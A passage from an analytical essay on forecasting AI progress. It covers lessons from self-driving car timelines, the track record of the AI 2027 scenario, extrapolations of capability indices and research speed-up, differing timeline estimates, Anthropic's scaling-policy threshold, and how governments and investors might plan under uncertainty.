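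ln 98 / ln 4.1 ≈ 3.2 years,

which points to early 2020. But from 2016 to 2020 the distance grew only about 1.55-fold a year, at which rate the same improvement takes ten years. Companies decided for themselves which events to report, and most of these events would not have ended in a crash, so the calculation can't date a safe car. It does explain how one very good year could make the promises look reasonable.

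The remaining mistakes were also the hardest to fix. Most driving is uneventful, so extra miles mainly repeat situations that a car can already handle. Musk wrote in 2016 that worldwide regulatory approval would take about 6 billion miles of driving. In January 2026 he said safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data. Waymo had far fewer cars but opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, five years before Tesla launched a small robotaxi service in Austin. Tesla's service began with an employee in each car. Tesla's extra driving data did not make up for Waymo's other advantages, which included costlier sensors and detailed maps.

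Proving that a car is safe takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

By mid-2026, Waymo's driverless fleet had covered about the distance that a hundred cars would cover by driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for more than twelve years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo could measure its injury rate sooner than its death rate.

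Accidents delayed some companies by years and ended other companies' projects. Uber stopped its road tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. General Motors' Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman whom another driver had hit, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later. When companies promised self-driving cars, they treated a car that could usually drive itself as nearly finished, but most of the work was still to come.

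Software that writes drafts or programs doesn't need to be as reliable as a robotaxi, because someone can check its work before it does any harm. This is a good reason to expect language models to spread faster than robotaxis did. The reason is weaker for agents that make purchases or run systems unsupervised, because their rare mistakes matter much as a self-driving car's do.

### How *AI 2027* has been doing

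In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had written a scenario in 2021 that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following years.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It divided actual progress by predicted progress for each measure, and the average was about 65%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The average rises to 75% if all 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power, are counted equally.

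The grade also depends on which results count. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The group used Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5%, a gain of only a fifth of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, gave the same model's score as 80%, a gain of three-fifths of the predicted rise. It also noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% at the end of September, and called the prediction remarkably close. Developers often publish a second, higher score for a model that makes several attempts and picks one, which may explain the two different scores for Opus 4.1.

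Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmarks, data centres and the like. The most important part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the group's own figure for that was only 17%. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025. They said it had grown at roughly the rate they predicted, but from a lower starting point. If so, their forecast of the growth rate was more accurate than their original estimate of the starting point. But nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the revised figure is also an estimate.

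A reader of the newsletter raised the deeper objection that success with the first part of *AI 2027*'s forecast would be only weak evidence for the second. In the scenario, AI improves much as it has been doing until early 2027, then suddenly takes over most office work. Newman largely agreed, arguing that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland thinks useful evidence will appear earlier, if people look for it carefully.

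In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed one on SWE-bench Verified. They also admitted mistakes, since China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects and the survey they used found no increase in public concern about AI.

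By November the group thought it had been too cautious on the measure Newman cared about. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. If METR is right about how much of the acceleration AI caused, the group's slower revised forecasts were less accurate on this point than the original scenario.

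Aschenbrenner's essays have a similarly mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his major predictions as on track, four as still undecided, and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall away.

### Whether the record is fair evidence

People remember striking failures, which is largely why Hanson's forecast of centuries and Ng's table of what AI couldn't do are well known. Suppose that half of all forecasts are too low and half too high, and that people retell 50% of the low ones but only 10% of the high ones. Then five out of six retold forecasts will be too low, even though the forecasters had no bias. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario likewise attracted readers because it had turned out well, and when enough people write scenarios, some will do well by luck.

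The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 of the predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, so its record includes the misses as well as the successes. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event looked beforehand, since anyone can score well by predicting likely events.

The choice of questions also distorts the record. Researchers usually build benchmarks that current models fail but that seem within reach, and Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. A forecaster who assumes that models will soon do well on any new benchmark will therefore look accurate, even if many unmeasured abilities are hardly improving.

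Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions its author made in January 2026. By August, the author judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. AI had solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, including a task the author had given an 80% chance, but was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. The author notes that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another underestimate. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long.

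Most of the underestimates come from the same few years and the same technology, so they are much weaker evidence of a permanent human tendency to underestimate progress than the same number of independent cases would be. Some forecasters have also adjusted already. The 2025 survey's participants expected fast progress and came close on most of the benchmarks. Moving every AI forecast earlier because past ones were too slow may therefore correct for an error that the forecasters have already fixed.

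A fairer test would choose its questions by a fixed rule, include ordinary work that no developer is training for, and score two simple methods, "no change" and "continue the trend", alongside the human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute could do this with questions it already asks its panel. For example, the latest round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers METR's time horizons, and both methods give a definite prediction for them.

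## What the arguments imply for forecasts made today

A forecaster in late 2026 can use present ability, trends and task difficulty together, because each suits a different kind of question. Most bad forecasts made with these methods come from using one to answer a question that suits another.

### Matching the method to the question

Present ability is the best guide to the next few months, since most of the models people will use in that time already exist. It is also the best starting point for forecasting adoption, because an organisation can only adopt what it can buy and test. Extrapolating trends suits tasks that AI already does in part, but for tasks it can't do at all, the forecaster has to reason from their difficulty, as Erdil does.

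An employer like Epoch AI, planning for the end of 2027, would need to consider what models can do now, how fast they are improving, and what new abilities would require. Models already make acceptable charts, so the only open question is how soon staff will hand that step over. On the 11 tasks in Epoch's trial, the best average score rose from 65% to 82% in under a month. Further improvement by the end of 2027 is therefore likely, but two rounds so close together aren't enough to predict when it will come. Epoch's trial doesn't measure whether a model gets better at a job over several months, so a forecast about that has to start from what such learning would require, for example long records of one person's work and some way to tell good work from bad.

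Institutional approval is a poor measure of AI adoption when people can use AI without permission. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Someone who looked only at what law firms had formally bought could have missed most of that increase.

Trend forecasts often fail because the forecaster picks the wrong rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting on 14 January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20, but she guessed higher to allow for a possible speed-up. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she expected for the year had happened within seven weeks. That estimate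 was noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but METR's May estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview suggests she was right to think her forecast too low.

A forecast based on a trend also has to specify what level the trend must reach. The AI Futures Project used to extend the trend in time horizons to forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will start to grow faster than exponentially. The usual argument that they will, given by Todd, is that an AI able to plan and correct itself through a project of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A reader replied that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can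 finish a multi-week task is not yet ready to direct a project that lasts years.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extend *coding uplift*, the factor u by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Since u = 1 means no help at all, they extrapolate u − 1:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d),

where u₀ is the uplift today and d is the time that u − 1 takes to double. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast and d is six months, they will work twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in 18 months. This measure is closer to what a company cares about than hours on a benchmark. Its weakness is the starting figure, which often comes from programmers' own impressions. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

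Forecasting from a task's difficulty fails when the forecaster is wrong about what the task requires. In Cotra's Bio Anchors report, training takes at least a million times as much compute if the model needs feedback that arrives after months or years rather than seconds or minutes. In 2020 nobody knew which kind of feedback most work would require, and this is still unknown for many jobs.

### Two years from a score of 174

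The ECI allows a worked example, because Epoch has measured its trend and the record in November 2026 was a round 174. The score two years later is

174 + 2 × points gained per year.

| Assumption | Points per year | Score in November 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trend since September 2024 continues | 14 | 202 |
| Spending growth slows, and methods improve as before | 10.6 | 195 |
| Spending growth slows, and methods slow with it | 6.5 | 187 |
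| Progress runs at twice the trend | 28 | 230 |

The two middle rows show the scores if growth in training compute falls immediately from about 4.5-fold a year to twofold. If the slowdown began a year from now, those scores would be about 199 and 194.

The starting point affects the forecast almost as much as the slowdown does. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was six points above Epoch's trend line. If that was partly luck, and the best score in November 2028 is back on the line, that score will be 196 even if progress hasn't slowed. A score of 195 would therefore be poor evidence that spending had held AI back.

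The last row extends METR's estimate for Anthropic to the whole industry, which is generous. METR's figure for models from all developers was 1.4, which would give about 213. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch's rate of 14 points a year also includes most of the year in which METR thinks Anthropic sped up, so doubling it counts some of the acceleration twice.

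A forecaster who gave the first row a 40% chance and each of the others 20% would get an average of 203, almost the same as the simple trend. But the highest and lowest scenarios are 43 points apart, about three years of progress at the recent pace, so someone who planned only for the average would be badly prepared for either.

The range could be wider still, because none of the rows lets the pace change again. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI now gains 28 points a year and that the pace doubles with every 28 points gained. The first 28 points take a year, the next 28 take six months, and the 28 after that take three:

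1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years.

The score would become infinite by November 2028, which is impossible, so something would have to slow it first. If each 28 points instead cut the pace by a fifth, because researchers had used up the easier ideas, the score would reach about 224. Both calculations start at the same pace and differ only in whether AI's help with research grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. A few months of data are not enough to tell.

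### From a score to jobs and risks

A gain of 28 points is nearly as large as the rise since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The effects of another such gain are harder to predict, because a job can depend on a model's weakest ability, while an index combines many abilities.

Suppose a job needs ten abilities and fails if any one of them fails. A model succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 20% of the time on the tenth, so it completes

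0.99⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 18%

of jobs. If developers raise the nine from 99% to 99.9%, they multiply the odds of success on each by ten. That counts as a large gain on a scale like the ECI, yet the model still completes only 20% of jobs. If they raise the tenth ability from 20% to 60% and leave the rest alone, it completes 55%. Differences of this kind may explain why Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI but scored 17 percentage points apart on Epoch's own work.

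Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that each additional point on the ECI now speeds up AI software research by a larger factor than earlier points did. If so, the next 28 points will speed up research more than the last 28 did, and a forecaster who extrapolates only the score will miss this increase.

Results also depend on how the index is scaled. In the spring, Todd compared an outside estimate that put Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch's trend with Anthropic's version of the index, which showed about six months of progress in two months for the same model. He guessed that Anthropic's version contained more programming and agent tasks. A reader answered that the outside estimate was only a conversion of Anthropic's figures. If the reader is right, the same data put the model both on trend and far ahead of it.

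Risk depends on even more factors that the index leaves out, including who can use a model and what protections exist. Sarma and colleagues would assess a new ability by whether it shifts the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, or weakens existing safeguards against biological threats. Whatever its score, a model that finds software flaws is more dangerous if criminals get it before the software's maintainers do.

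### Why current forecasts differ

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now all think a *superhuman AI researcher* will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task, and so could automate all white-collar work. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for the AI researcher, and he gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

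The METR report was the biggest reason for the change. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's doubling in pace, measured on a logarithmic scale, its part is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is the figure the group uses. The group then estimated a date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
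| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The close agreement counts for less than it seems to, because several of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic. If METR has overstated AI's share of the acceleration, more than one of the dates will be too early. Some of the simple extrapolations could instead be too late, because they leave out any further speed-up from automation. Lifland and colleagues, who published five days after METR, warned that their modelling might contain errors and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had made the present speed-up look so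 unlikely.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI or a similar milestone moved from 2027 in the summer of 2024 to 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. In February the group still expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then brought Kokotajlo's date for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the group had adopted a shorter doubling time and a lower required time horizon. Revising a forecast as evidence arrives is reasonable, but revisions this large show how much the date depends on the latest estimate of the growth rate.

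Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article about AI speeding up its own development, that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the evidence supports earlier dates but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who made one of the best-known capability arguments, that models don't learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

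One forecaster at Redwood Research was more cautious earlier in 2026, before METR's report, and gave slightly less than a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. That was almost double the previous estimate. The same forecaster expected AI to succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The low figure therefore reflects the view that AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to check or needs new ideas, rather than doubts about its programming.

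Some forecasts are much later. The survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite gives median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey dates from 2023, before reasoning models existed, so the respondents' forecasts may have changed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more current argument for slow change. They expect AI's part in research to grow gradually, and they doubt that more research always means faster progress, citing a study of over a billion citations which found that new ideas have more trouble displacing old ones in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project agrees that change will be gradual in the sense of being continuous, but points out that a continuous curve can be extremely steep.

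Most of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether that speed-up leads to further speed-ups. In the spring Todd accepted an estimate that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. On that basis he expected AGI in three to four years if the trend continued and in one to two if it accelerated. By November the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 1.7 times as fast.

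Under the formula for uplift, a forecast is sensitive to the two speed-up estimates it starts from. If the speed-up rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold, and another six months at that rate would bring the speed-up to about 3.5. If it was already 1.4 in the spring, the same extrapolation gives only 2.2. Most of the spring estimates were informal, so nobody can rule out either 1.2 or 1.4.

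Definitions explain part of the remaining difference between forecasts. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher years before hospitals and courts let AI replace their staff, so forecasts of 2027 for the first and the 2040s for the second could both be right. But Sarma and colleagues note that even people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often disagree about dates.

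### Anthropic's threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic applied the trajectory argument to its own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes *or expects* overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation, rather than growth in computing or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

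Early that month, in the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had probably already met it, and METR thought it plausible that models from July had crossed the early-warning line. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

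Someone who follows the capability argument strictly would reject that reasoning, since the company attributed an effect to its models without claiming to have observed it. But waiting to observe the effect would delay the response. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the best ECI score extends about five points either side of the trend. A company that doubled its pace would gain an extra 14 points a year, so its typical score would take about four months to reach the top of that interval, and it would take almost nine months before even a score that was low by chance rose above it. By then the company would have made as much progress as the old pace would have produced in nearly a year and a half.

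The drawback of acting on expectations is that outsiders can't check them. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report leave them little evidence, and investors reading a share filing may take an expectation of rapid progress as good news. The wording also let Anthropic accept the threshold without saying whether its existing models had crossed it. A developer could still benefit from acting early, and lose less credibility, if it published the forecast behind its decision, with a range for its scores over the next six months.

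### Laws, projects and the cost of a trend that stops

A law that takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force will apply to the models of late 2028. In the four ECI scenarios, those models score between 13 and 56 points above today's record. Even 13 points is nearly a year of progress at the recent pace, so a law that lists what AI can't do will probably be out of date when it takes effect. So will software that a company spends two years building around a current model's weaknesses. Lawmakers and companies can avoid some of the problem by naming an ability and a test for it, and making their response depend on the result.

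Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers of this kind. They suggest that governments rethink any plan with a long timeline once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger needs more detail. Redwood Research found that AI can already often do massive software tasks if the results are easy to check, whereas Epoch's trial suggests that models still struggle with less tidy work. Two officials could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether AI had met the condition. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if AI transforms the economy this decade.

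Preparing often makes sense long before forecasters agree. If preparation costs C and would avoid a loss of L, it is worth paying for when the probability p of the event satisfies

p > C / L.

Suppose a government can pay $20 million for a team of AI evaluators who would prevent $1 billion of harm if a dangerous ability arrived within two years. The team is worth funding if the chance of that happening is above 2%, so someone who puts it at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% should both fund the team. If a measure costs 40% of the loss it would avoid, only the second person should fund it, and a better forecast would be valuable. This comparison assumes that the government can estimate the harm, which is often the hardest part.

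Investors face the opposite problem, since they lose most if the trend stops. Suppose a cloud company builds for demand that grows at 94% a year, but demand grows at 40%. After two years it has customers for only about half of its capacity, and its lenders still expect payment. It could limit the loss by building in stages and deciding on each stage once the last one is full, but it will then fall behind a bolder rival if the trend holds.

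Mowshowitz asks for plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the events happen that year and has no fallback. Lifland and colleagues go further and want companies to pause or slow frontier development until an international agreement is in place. Unlike building a data centre, pausing sacrifices relatively little if the trend was about to stop anyway, because few better models would have followed. It sacrifices the most if progress would have continued quickly and safely, so the case against a pause depends on expecting rapid progress as well as on trusting developers to control the result.
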